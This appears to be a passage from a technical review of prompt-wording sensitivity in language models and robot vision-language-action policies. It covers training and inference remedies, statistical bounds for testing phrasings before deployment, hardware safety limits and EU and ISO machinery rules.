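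On new examples of the training tasks, PPCL reduced divergence for both Llama models. In Llama 3.2 1B, divergence was 0.024 with PPCL, compared with 0.109 after training on one phrasing. But plain training on several phrasings had already reduced it to about 0.03. On unseen tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence of all the methods, at 0.088, compared with 0.070 after training on one phrasing.

PPCL had one good result in the thesis, where PPCL with Llama 3.1 8B had the model's highest score on the worst phrasing, 56.3. In the September paper, the same combination scored 47.0, lower than ordinary training on a single phrasing.

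CoIN, the other method, works on the hidden states inside the network. For each training example it takes the hidden state $h$, the state $h^+$ of the same example under another phrasing, and the states $h^-$ of different examples. It then adds the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{h^-} e^{\text{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}} ,$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two states and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when two phrasings of one example produce similar states and different examples produce dissimilar ones, even if they share a phrasing.

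CoIN separated the states very well at the position where training applied the loss. Two phrasings of one example were more similar than two different examples by 0.74 to 0.79, while no other method exceeded 0.063. However, that position comes after the correct answer, which isn't available when someone uses the model. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts to answer, most of CoIN's advantage was gone.

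Sadrieh therefore moved the loss to the end of the prompt and retrained the two small models. The difference in similarity at that position rose from 0.21 in one model and 0.08 in the other to 0.61 in both. Their answers became no more consistent, and their average scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points. The training had pulled the hidden states of equivalent prompts together, so this is evidence against the idea Liu and Chu favour, that models are sensitive because they push those states apart.

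Plain training on several phrasings matched or beat both PPCL and CoIN in all but a few cases. Earlier studies had reported good results for both methods. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't tune CoIN's settings, so better settings might narrow the gap.

### Merging conflicting gradients

Sadrieh's own method starts from the observation that a phrasing can be good for one question and bad for another. He measures this with

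$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst phrasing's average score}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst score on each question}} .$$

In the earlier example with 100 questions, both prompts scored 80% but 20 answers flipped. The numerator is 0 and the denominator is 20 points, so $\rho$ is 1. If prompt B had lost ten questions and gained none, the numerator and denominator would both be 10 points and $\rho$ would be 0. Averaged over the models and test datasets, $\rho$ was 54%. More than half of the variation on individual questions therefore came from the interaction between phrasing and question, which no fixed ranking of the phrasings could explain.

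The average combines results ranging from 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, to over 70% on some other tests. The measure also can't distinguish a systematic interaction from haphazard flips between nearly tied answers, since both widen the gap on single questions without changing the averages. In either case, replacing a bad template with a better one would leave much of the variation.

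During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, with one number per weight that determines how the update changes it. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings pushed 57% of the weights in opposite directions. Sadrieh and Štefánik report a range of 57% to 64% for the two Llama models. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which are closest to the input text.

The conflict is less serious than these figures make it seem. If each of five phrasings, about the average number here, pushed every weight up or down at random, 94% of the weights would show a conflict. The gradients mostly agreed, with an average cosine of 0.54. Averaging them shortened the combined gradient by about a fifth, as expected from that cosine. The part that cancels is the part on which the phrasings disagree, so losing it isn't obviously harmful.

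Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two methods, combines the gradients differently. It first sets the smallest 20% of each phrasing's numbers to zero. For each weight, it then adds up what is left and keeps the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the numbers that have this sign. Here is a made-up case with three phrasings and five weights, in which brackets mark the numbers that the first step removes:

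| Weight | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Plain average | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | (0.1) | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.13 | −0.90 |
| 5 | (0.1) | (−0.1) | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

For the second weight, A and C together outweigh B, so the method ignores B and makes a larger change than the plain average would. For the fourth, C outweighs A and B combined, so the method ignores both. The sign therefore depends on the total size of the changes in each direction, and a minority of phrasings can determine it. The second method, Prompt-DARE, randomly removes 20% of the numbers in the first step and scales up the rest to compensate.

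Sadrieh measured the variance of each question's score across phrasings, counting only questions that the model answered correctly under at least one of them. These are the results for the two models whose weights he trained in full:

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B, variance | Average score | Worst phrasing | Qwen3 0.6B, variance | Average score | Worst phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasings shuffled | 0.114 | 52.2 | 30.9 | 0.124 | 54.8 | 44.1 |
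| All phrasings of an example in one batch | 0.119 | 50.4 | 28.9 | 0.111 | 54.7 | 43.4 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 0.056 | 54.1 | 44.0 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.063 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 0.056 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Compared with shuffling, merging cut the variance by roughly half but lowered scores by two to four points for Llama and less than one for Qwen. With Prompt-TIES, Llama's typical deviation, the square root of the variance, fell from 34 points to 26. Scores on the worst phrasing hardly improved in most cases, which is consistent with a method that acts on single questions.

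Some of the extra consistency may come from questions the model now always gets wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions where the shuffled model had been especially erratic. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every phrasing, and one of those four answers was wrong. The variance measure leaves out such questions, so it can fall when a model that used to be right half the time becomes wrong every time. Qwen's average score barely changed, though, so gains elsewhere must have offset any such losses.

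The benefit largely disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Compared with shuffling, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance from 0.031 to 0.026 in Llama and raised it slightly in Qwen. Sadrieh trained these models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, and he suspects that LoRA updates can't be merged number by number. But both large models used LoRA and neither small one did, so model size could also be the cause. Merging also requires memory for a separate gradient per phrasing. The September paper doesn't test merging, so the evidence comes only from the thesis.

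### Voting over several phrasings

Someone who can't retrain a model can ask it the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. This voting doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, unlike contextual calibration, which corrects the bias of a single prompt.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each wording has a 70% chance of producing the right one, independently of the others. With five wordings, the chance that at least three are right is

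$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 84\% .$$

Voting also makes the answer more stable. Two people who each ask once will get different answers 42% of the time. If each of them uses five new wordings and takes a vote, they will disagree 27% of the time.

The gain depends on the errors falling on different questions under different wordings. In all three of these made-up tests, a single wording scores 70% on average:

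| How the errors are distributed | Score after voting over five wordings |
|---|---|
| Every question has a 70% chance under each wording | 84% |
| 70% of questions are always right, 30% always wrong | 70% |
| Half of the questions are always right, half have a 40% chance | 66% |

In the second test, the wordings share all their errors, so voting can't correct any of them. In the third, voting lowers accuracy, because a majority is more likely to be wrong than a single answer when each answer has less than a one-half chance of being right. A developer can't use the average score to tell these cases apart.

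Real models probably lie in between. Sadrieh's 54% suggests that different wordings often fail on different questions, which favours voting. But in the hand-marked answers from *Flaw or Artifact?*, 73% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 templates, so a vote over those templates could have changed the result on at most the other 27%.

Averaging the model's probabilities uses more information than counting votes. If "cupboard" has probabilities of 90%, 45% and 45% under three wordings, "fridge" wins the vote by two to one, but "cupboard" wins on average with 60%. Both methods require running the model once for each wording, and someone has to check that the wordings mean the same thing. Neither method is easy to apply to a robot's movements. If an arm passes an obstacle on the left under one wording of a command and on the right under another, the average path goes through the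 obstacle.

### Rewriting a robot's command

Watts and Cui's method turns an incoming command into one that the robot's policy handles well. They first collected more than 5,000 phrases with scores. For eight tasks they could simulate, the score was the policy's success rate over 36 rollouts. For about 200 other tasks, they had only recordings of demonstrations, so they scored each phrase by how closely the policy's predicted gripper action matched the recorded one. On simulated tasks, the correlation between this substitute score and actual success was 0.54.

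Claude then condensed the scores into 10 to 20 written rules. One rule is never to replace "plate" with "dish", and another is to change "onto" to "on". A language model rewrites each user command once according to these rules before the robot moves, and the policy itself stays the same.

Watts and Cui tested the rules with π0 on 12 tasks that were not used to develop them, using three models to do the rewriting. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

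| Type of request | Success without rewriting | Relative gain with the rules | Implied success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 24.5% | 24% to 27% | 30% to 31% |
| Written by people | 23.0% | 20% to 25% | 28% to 29% |
| Natural, written by a model | 26.0% | 16% to 21% | 30% to 31% |

A relative gain of 16% to 27% is four to seven percentage points, and the robot still fails about seven times in ten. These gains are also for the best of three types of rulebook, which Watts and Cui identified using the same tests, so they may be slightly overstated.

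Part of the improvement comes from rewriting itself, even without the rules. When Claude did the rewriting, results with the rules were better than with a single generic instruction by 27% on convoluted requests, 11% on requests from people and 5% on natural requests written by a model, though the last difference could be due to chance. On the standard commands, rewriting without the rules lowered success from 36.1% to 30.5%, although this comparison is rough because there was only one command per task.

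For π0.5 on LIBERO, a new set of rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten fine-tuned tasks, removing about two thirds of the failures. Most of this gain may come from changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove", which raised success by 45 points on about nine phrases. If all nine were among the 100 phrases for fine-tuned tasks, this substitution would account for about four points. The rules didn't change success on ten tasks outside the fine-tuning data, where wording already had little effect on π0.5.

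The method delays the robot's start by about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the rewriting model. It also needs a simulator and many rollouts for each policy. Watts and Cui haven't tried it on a real robot.

### Checking every movement

A different approach uses several phrasings of the command throughout the rollout. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CoVer. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model writes eight versions of the command. At every decision, the policy proposes five short sequences of movement for each version, 40 in total. A second network, the verifier, scores how well each proposal fits the camera image and the user's original command. CoVer picks the version with the highest average score, and then the best proposal for that version.

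The verifier's training data contain only successful demonstrations, so Kwok and colleagues created mismatched examples by pairing each image and command with movements from other demonstrations. They then trained the verifier to score the true pair highest.

They tested it in simulation with commands chosen to be difficult. The approximate figures are calculated from the gains they report.

| System | Four familiar tasks | Three tasks with distracting objects |
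|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with one random rephrasing | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 trained on rephrased commands | 44% | about 49% |
| π0 with CoVer | about 58% | about 61% |
| π0 with both | 65.5% | 62.0% |

CoVer did better than training on rephrased commands, and combining the two did best. On two tasks with a real arm, success was 30 and 60 percentage points higher than with the policy trained on rephrasings. With π0.5 on three harder simulated tasks, average success rose from 3.8% to 13.1%, mostly because one task improved from 10.7% to 33.3%.

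Watts and Cui got the opposite result when they ran CoVer on their own 12 tasks. Its success rate was 21.6% on convoluted requests, 22.8% on natural ones and 26.4% on standard commands, against 24.5%, 26.0% and 36.1% for the unmodified policy. They checked two possible reasons. With the verifier off, their set-up reproduced Kwok and colleagues' published baseline, and counting a task as successful as soon as the goal was reached did not change the conclusion. Their tasks differed from those of Kwok and colleagues, and many involved objects whose names never appeared in the training commands, so the verifier may work poorly with unfamiliar objects. Both groups were testing a rival to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

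CoVer also slows every decision. On one high-end graphics card, π0.5 took 56 milliseconds to produce a single proposal, and π0.5 with CoVer took 453 milliseconds for 16. The experiments used 40 proposals, which would take about 1.1 seconds if the time keeps growing at the same rate. That delay may be acceptable for stacking blocks but not for catching something about to fall.

### Giving the command more weight

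Rewriting and checking help little if the policy relies mainly on visual input. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without commands succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts on 24 simulated tasks, close to the 47.8% for a policy trained with them.

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, try to correct this by running the policy twice at each step, with the command and without it. Let $s(a \mid o, l)$ be the score of action $a$ given the observation $o$ and the command $l$, and $s(a \mid o, \varnothing)$ the score without a command. The robot then uses

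$$\tilde{s}(a) = s(a \mid o, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\bigl[s(a \mid o, l) - s(a \mid o, \varnothing)\bigr], \qquad \gamma > 1 .$$

The bracket contains the difference that the command makes, and $\gamma$ enlarges it. Suppose a user asks for the blue cup but a red one is closer:

| Action | Score without the command | Score with the command | Adjusted score, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the red cup | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
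| Grasp the blue cup | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

An ordinary policy would take the red cup, because the command shifts the scores towards the blue one but not far enough. The adjusted policy takes the blue cup. The adjustment also amplifies mistakes. If "hot plate" wrongly draws the arm towards a plate, doubling the command's influence will draw it there more strongly.

Zhan and colleagues combine this steering with training on paraphrases that a language model wrote. On LIBERO commands that they had reworded in five ways while keeping the goal, these were the average success rates:

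| Policy | Unchanged | Steering only | Paraphrase training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 45.1% | 49.3% | 66.8% | 65.5% |
| π0.5 | 75.6% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 78.7% |

Nearly all of π0's improvement came from the paraphrases. For π0.5, the combination added three points. The gains were much larger when commands were missing words or blank, and Zhan and colleagues also count these gains as robustness. With a blank command, steering alone raised π0's success rate from 25% to 63%. But a robot that completes a task nobody requested is relying on the scene, and steering is supposed to suppress that reliance.

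### Asking the user

None of these methods can resolve an ambiguous command, like the earlier "pick up the cup" when a mug and a paper cup are on the table, so the robot should ask which one is meant. Deciding when to ask is difficult because a language model may be confident and wrong.

In KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model lists possible next actions and gives each one a probability. The robot keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold set by conformal prediction, a statistical technique. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

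To set the threshold, the developer collects $n$ example situations for which the right action is known. Each situation's error score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action. For a target failure rate $\varepsilon$, the developer sorts these scores and takes the score $\hat q$ at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. The robot then keeps all actions with probability at least $1 - \hat q$.

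With 99 examples and a target of 10%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the threshold is 30%. The robot would ask about the cup if the model gave the mug 55% and the paper cup 40%, but would pick up the mug without asking if the mug had 90%. The guarantee holds because the score of a new situation from the same source as the 99 examples is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right action is on the robot's list.

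This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model gets a lower threshold and asks the person more often. But it assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the action. Above all, it assumes that users will phrase their commands and arrange their rooms as in the examples. Later methods that rely on this calibration make the same assumption.

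The guarantee is also an average, so the robot can meet it while handling one group of commands badly. Suppose that 90% of the example commands use standard wording and 10% use slang, and that the list contains the right action for 99% of the standard commands but only 59% of the slang ones. The overall rate is 95%. In a household where half of the commands are in slang, the rate falls to 79%, and the robot cannot detect this from its own probabilities. Recalibrating with commands from that household would restore the average, but somebody would first have to collect them and record what each one meant.

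## What a robot would have to show before deployment

KnowNo's guarantee holds only if people phrase their commands as they did in the calibration examples. A developer's claim that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of the ways people ask for a task is likewise only as reliable as the sample of phrasings behind it. A large number of rollouts can make that sample look much bigger than it is.

### Counting phrasings instead of rollouts

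Suppose a robot succeeds with all of $n$ phrasings, drawn independently and at random from what users say. If a share $p$ of all phrasings fail, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses an exact formula to bound the probability of an event that never occurs in a test. If a robot is tested on 300 phrasings and never fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, compared with 26% if it is tested on only ten.

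A robot can pass such a test reliably only if its true failure rate is well below the claimed limit. If it fails on 0.5% of phrasings, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If it fails on 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 470 phrasings to support the same claim.

Now suppose the developer tests ten phrasings on 50 layouts each, and all 500 rollouts succeed. Treating the rollouts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. But if each phrasing either always works or always fails, testing it on 49 more layouts gives no more information about wording, and the bound is still 26%. The stove commands in *Rephrase Before You Act* nearly fit this case, since each either always worked or almost never did.

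For cases in between, statisticians use the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts written from shared templates. With $n$ rollouts in total, $m$ for each phrasing, the effective number of independent rollouts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} .$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes under one phrasing are. It is 0 if wording makes no difference and 1 if each phrasing always works or always fails. For 500 clean rollouts with ten phrasings:

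| $\rho$ | Effective number of rollouts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Using $n_{\text{eff}}$ in the formula for the bound is an approximation. It also requires a value for $\rho$, which can't be estimated from a test without failures because all the outcomes are the same. Unless earlier tests give a good estimate, the cautious choice is to set $\rho$ to 1, which makes $n_{\text{eff}}$ the number of phrasings.

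The same reasoning applies to other things that vary. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, regardless of how many rollouts each object gets. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts from the state the last one left, so the independent unit is a whole run. A home robot that puts a cup in the wrong place also changes the scene for the next command.

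A developer with a fixed number of rollouts therefore learns the most by running each phrasing once, each time on a newly drawn layout. Repeats are useful afterwards, to check whether a phrasing that failed once fails every time. At two minutes each, 300 rollouts take ten hours. A developer who wants to make the 1% claim separately for each of 50 tasks needs 15,000 rollouts, or 500 hours.

### The precision of ordinary robot tests

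Most robot experiments are too small to support claims of this kind. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and notes that this leaves the estimate uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near one half. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. Even a perfect score leaves considerable uncertainty when there are so few trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% for 20 out of 20.

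Comparing two policies takes fewer rollouts if both are tested with the same phrasings on the same layouts, because only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails show which is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 matched pairs can establish a 20-point difference, though the number depends on how often the policies disagree.

Sequential tests save more trials by letting the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* describes one that reduces the number of trials by up to 32%, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores for partial success. Ordinary bounds, including $3/n$, don't allow the experimenter to decide when to stop based on the results. A developer who sees one failure in 300 phrasings can't continue to 470 and report the result as if 470 had been the plan. If they fix the failure, they need to test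 the system on a new sample, because it has now been changed in response to the first 300 phrasings.

Current policies would fail by too wide a margin for such details to matter. Even π0.5's 97.8% success rate with rewritten commands would not be enough, since a system that failed on 2.2% of phrasings would have about a 1 in 800 chance of passing the 300-phrasing test.

### Where the phrasings should come from

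A bound applies only to the population from which the developer drew the sample. The 2025 paper *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* makes this population explicit by defining a policy's performance as its average over a stated distribution of real environments. For a robot that takes commands, that distribution also has to include what people say to it.

Paraphrases from a language model tend to fall into groups that share vocabulary and sentence structure, so 300 of them may provide far fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence. They may also be easier or harder than real requests. A better method is to collect requests from people, as Watts and Cui did in their survey. The requests are close to independent if 300 people supply one each, but if 30 people supply ten each, the developer should treat each person as a cluster.

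The sample should also include ambiguous requests, to test whether the robot asks for clarification. It should include requests for a different task in the same scene, to detect a policy that ignores language.

If people will speak to the robot, the sample should be recordings. *VoicePilot* (2024) reports that when participants gave spoken commands to an assistive robot, the speech recogniser made mistakes, some participants spoke unclearly, and some started before the beep, which cut off their first words. Participants also judged success themselves, and sometimes thought the robot hadn't changed its behaviour when it had. A developer therefore needs a separate record of what the robot did.

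Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, trained versions of π0.5 that take speech directly, and tested them on two LIBERO suites with synthetic voices. With accents absent from its training data, one version's success rate fell from 69% to 38% on the Object suite but hardly changed on the Spatial suite. The success rate of a version with separate trained components for speech and movement fell by only one to four percentage points. Each condition had 500 rollouts but only ten new voices, so the results are limited evidence about accents in general.

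These suites are also a weak test of listening, because Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 often succeeds on them without a meaningful command. For comparison, Nan and colleagues report about 95% for a speech recogniser followed by the ordinary π0.5. They label the π0.5 part a "text oracle", which may mean it received the correct text. If so, the 95% leaves out recognition errors, which a user would need to know about.

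Each language needs its own sample too. A bound calculated from English speakers would not have predicted how π0.5 handled Dong and colleagues' translated commands. Even within one language, a pooled sample can hide a group for whom the robot usually fails, such as people with a strong regional accent.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the combination of model, prompt template, camera and control software that was tested. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often a policy acts, or how many past observations it receives, is enough to alter the system being evaluated.

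Good prompt layouts transfer poorly between language models, and command wordings can transfer poorly between robot policies too. In Watts and Cui's tests, adding a colour to an object's name only lowered π0.5's success. For π0, it raised success by 42 points for "keyboard", a word missing from the policy's training commands, and lowered it by 22 points for "plate". Commands that worked before can also fail with a new camera, because a paraphrase and a visual change can together cause a failure that neither causes alone.

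After an update, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same previously untested phrasings and count separately how many started working and how many stopped, since the overall success rate can stay the same even when some phrasings no longer work. Phrasings that failed in the past are worth keeping as a permanent test, although passing them is no evidence that the robot will handle new ones.

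This is difficult for a robot that relies on a language model hosted by another company, because that company may change the model. The robot's maker would need either a fixed version or notice of each change and time to repeat the tests.

### Failing a task and causing harm

A test has to record harm separately from task success, including in successful rollouts, because success rates don't measure harm. A robot that stays still because it doesn't understand "hot plate" has failed the task, usually without hurting anyone. A robot that fetches the right cup but knocks a person's arm on the way counts as a success even though it caused harm.

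Rabanser and colleagues do this for software agents. They count how often an agent breaks a constraint, rate the severity $w$ of each violation from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high), and calculate

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{violation}] .$$

They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because a rare catastrophe would barely change the average. The score itself can also hide serious harm. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%. For a robot, a low-severity violation could be a spilled drink and a high-severity one a broken wrist, so a developer should also report serious harm as a separate number.

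Testing phrasings can't establish that serious harm is very rare. To support a claim that fewer than one command in 100,000 leads to serious harm, a developer would need to test about 300,000 independent phrasings without any causing it. At one a minute, that would take nearly seven months of continuous operation. Engineers therefore limit harm with equipment whose behaviour doesn't depend on the command.

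### Limits outside the language model

A safety controller can read the arm's position and speed, and slow or stop the arm if either leaves its permitted range. It doesn't process the command, so no wording can change what it allows. This guarantee still depends on working sensors and brakes, but engineers can test those without trying different wordings of a command.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the international standard for industrial robots, has sections on several such functions, including monitoring speed, limiting stopping time and distance, and restricting motion by mechanical stops or software. For robots that work near people, it also covers limiting power and force, and monitoring the distance between person and robot.

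In separation monitoring, the limits on an arm's speed and its distance from people have to work together. If a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. An arm moving towards them at one metre per second could cover up to another half metre. The controller must therefore begin stopping the arm while they are at least 1.3 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. A slower arm can work closer to people and also does less damage if it hits someone, since halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

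Software can also check a plan before the arm moves. If a language model writes a program, as in ARCHITECT, a separate checker can reject any step that uses a forbidden object or enters a restricted zone. A VLA produces only a short stretch of movement at a time, so a checker can test where the arm is about to go but has no written goal to examine.

A robot needs a way to stop that bypasses the language model. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that acts only when the spoken command ends in "execute". The word "STOP" halts it until the user says "OKAY". Three people each spoke 30 commands, and recognition averaged 98%. The confidence interval correctly treats each speaker as one observation and extends about six points either way.

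In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a speech recogniser caught "stop robot" in all ten attempts, in noise like a busy restaurant's. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a miss rate above 25%, and all of them came from one speaker. A spoken stop command is useful alongside a physical button, but it shouldn't replace the button.

A better instruction isn't a substitute for stopping. In the simulations of *RoboThink* (2026), a policy that had carried out three short sequences of movement for the wrong task completed the corrected task in only 7% of episodes. When the robot first retraced its movements, success rose to 91%. Retracing works if an arm has reached towards the wrong cup, but not if the robot has already poured the milk.

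### A kitchen and a factory

These made-up examples show which misunderstandings the limits would catch:

| Command | What the robot does | Effect of speed, force and zone limits | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: "Clear that lot away" | Swings its arm towards a child at the table | Slow or stop the arm | |
| Kitchen: "Put the tub on the side" (the counter) | Puts a plastic tub on the hot stove | Prevent it only if the stove is a restricted zone | A plan check that recognises plastic and a hot stove |
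| Kitchen: "Bring me my tablets" | Brings someone else's tablets | None | A label scanner, or a locked cabinet |
| Factory: "Take it to the far bench" | Enters an aisle where someone is working | Slow or stop the arm | |
| Factory: "Let go of it" (the clamp) | Opens the gripper and drops the part | None | An interlock that allows release only over a fixture |
| Factory: "Use the short bolts" | Fits bolts of the wrong strength | None | A part scanner or a later inspection |

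The tablets and the bolts are the wrong objects, but the robot is allowed to handle them. It also moves gently and stays in its zone, so nothing triggers a stop. Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of mistake on a real arm, where π0.5 usually went for the original object after the command named another. In most kitchens that would mean picking up the wrong jar, but the same movement with a medicine bottle could be dangerous.

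Tighter restrictions can prevent more of these errors, but they also remove useful abilities. For example, a robot barred from the stove can't melt a plastic tub on it, but it also can't cook. If the robot is to handle medicines, the maker needs either a check that identifies the object independently of the policy or a person who confirms the choice. Confirmation works only if the robot then does what it announced. A language model could correctly read back "your tablets from the top shelf" while the VLA reaches for another box.

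### What the rules require

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the installation around it. ISO revised both parts in 2025. The new edition added cybersecurity rules and robot classes with their own safety requirements and test methods, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. Part 1's table of contents has no heading for learned models or language commands, but the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which could include predictable misunderstandings.

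The ISO standard excludes household consumer products, such as the kitchen robot, and service robots in places open to the public. However, ANSI, the American standards body, notes that the same safety principles can be used for non-industrial robots.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is law, and applies from 20 January 2027. (IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists the correction that moved the date from 14 January.) Until then, the older Machinery Directive remains in force. The regulation's general safety requirements contain several provisions that matter for a robot that takes commands:

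- Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations.
- If one control device can trigger several actions, it must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation.
- The stop control must have priority over the start controls.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

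None of these provisions mentions rewording or sets a number of phrasings to test. A manufacturer could still have to consider wording in its risk assessment, because the regulation's definition of foreseeable misuse covers what may result from readily predictable human behaviour. Saying "hot plate" for "stove" is predictable. But the duty concerns hazards, so a robot that safely did nothing when it heard "hot plate" would comply, even though it would be useless to the user.

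A robot can also obey the limit on acting beyond its defined task and still fetch a permitted object that is the wrong one. Bringing the wrong tablets is within the task if the manufacturer defines it as "fetch items from the shelf", but not if the manufacturer defines it as "fetch the requested item".

It is also unclear whether that provision covers a VLA whose weights stay fixed after sale. Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the regulation does not technically define "self-evolving behaviour". The definition matters because, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess machinery that uses machine learning with such behaviour to ensure a safety function. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned models out of safety functions.

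The rules for AI in machinery are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to put these requirements in place, and manufacturers can use standards made under the AI Act in the meantime.

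These requirements will cover only some robots. A UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), prepared for Northern Ireland, gives two conditions for coverage. The AI must serve a safety purpose or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must already belong to a category subject to outside assessment. AI used only for automation or convenience isn't covered. On this reading, a policy that only chooses which bolt to pick up, on a robot with an independent safety controller, may well fall outside the high-risk rules.

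Even the Machinery Regulation may not apply to the kitchen robot. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows that the original proposal excluded household appliances already covered by EU directives on electrical or radio equipment. A maker would have to determine early which law covers its product.

### Released models and restricted commands

Buyers can already test robot makers' published models. Wang and colleagues note that vendors including Xiaomi, NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence ship several of the six policies in the study for deployment. Standard LIBERO scores are a poor guide to how a policy handles reworded instructions, so a buyer should also ask for results on paraphrases.

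Wang and colleagues ran their paraphrase test three times with different random seeds, but each run used the same paraphrases. The small differences between runs therefore don't show how much a score would change with new paraphrases. All the tests were run in simulation, so they can't replace a trial with the buyer's own robot and staff.

A maker could also restrict what people may say. The 2023 system for verbal commands accepts 16 fixed commands, such as "move up" and "open tool". A tester can try every command on such a list instead of sampling from an open-ended range of phrasings, and the software can reject anything else. The main uncertainty is then whether the system recognises the commands, so tests need to sample speakers rather than phrasings. In the noisy test, the system recognised "open tool" and "close tool" only seven times out of ten each.

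A factory can train its staff to use such a list, and can replace "open tool" with a phrase that the recogniser transcribes more accurately. The choice is harder for a home robot, since people want one mainly because they can ask for things in their own words. A maker could allow free wording for harmless jobs such as tidying toys, and require a fixed phrase or a button press before the robot uses the stove.
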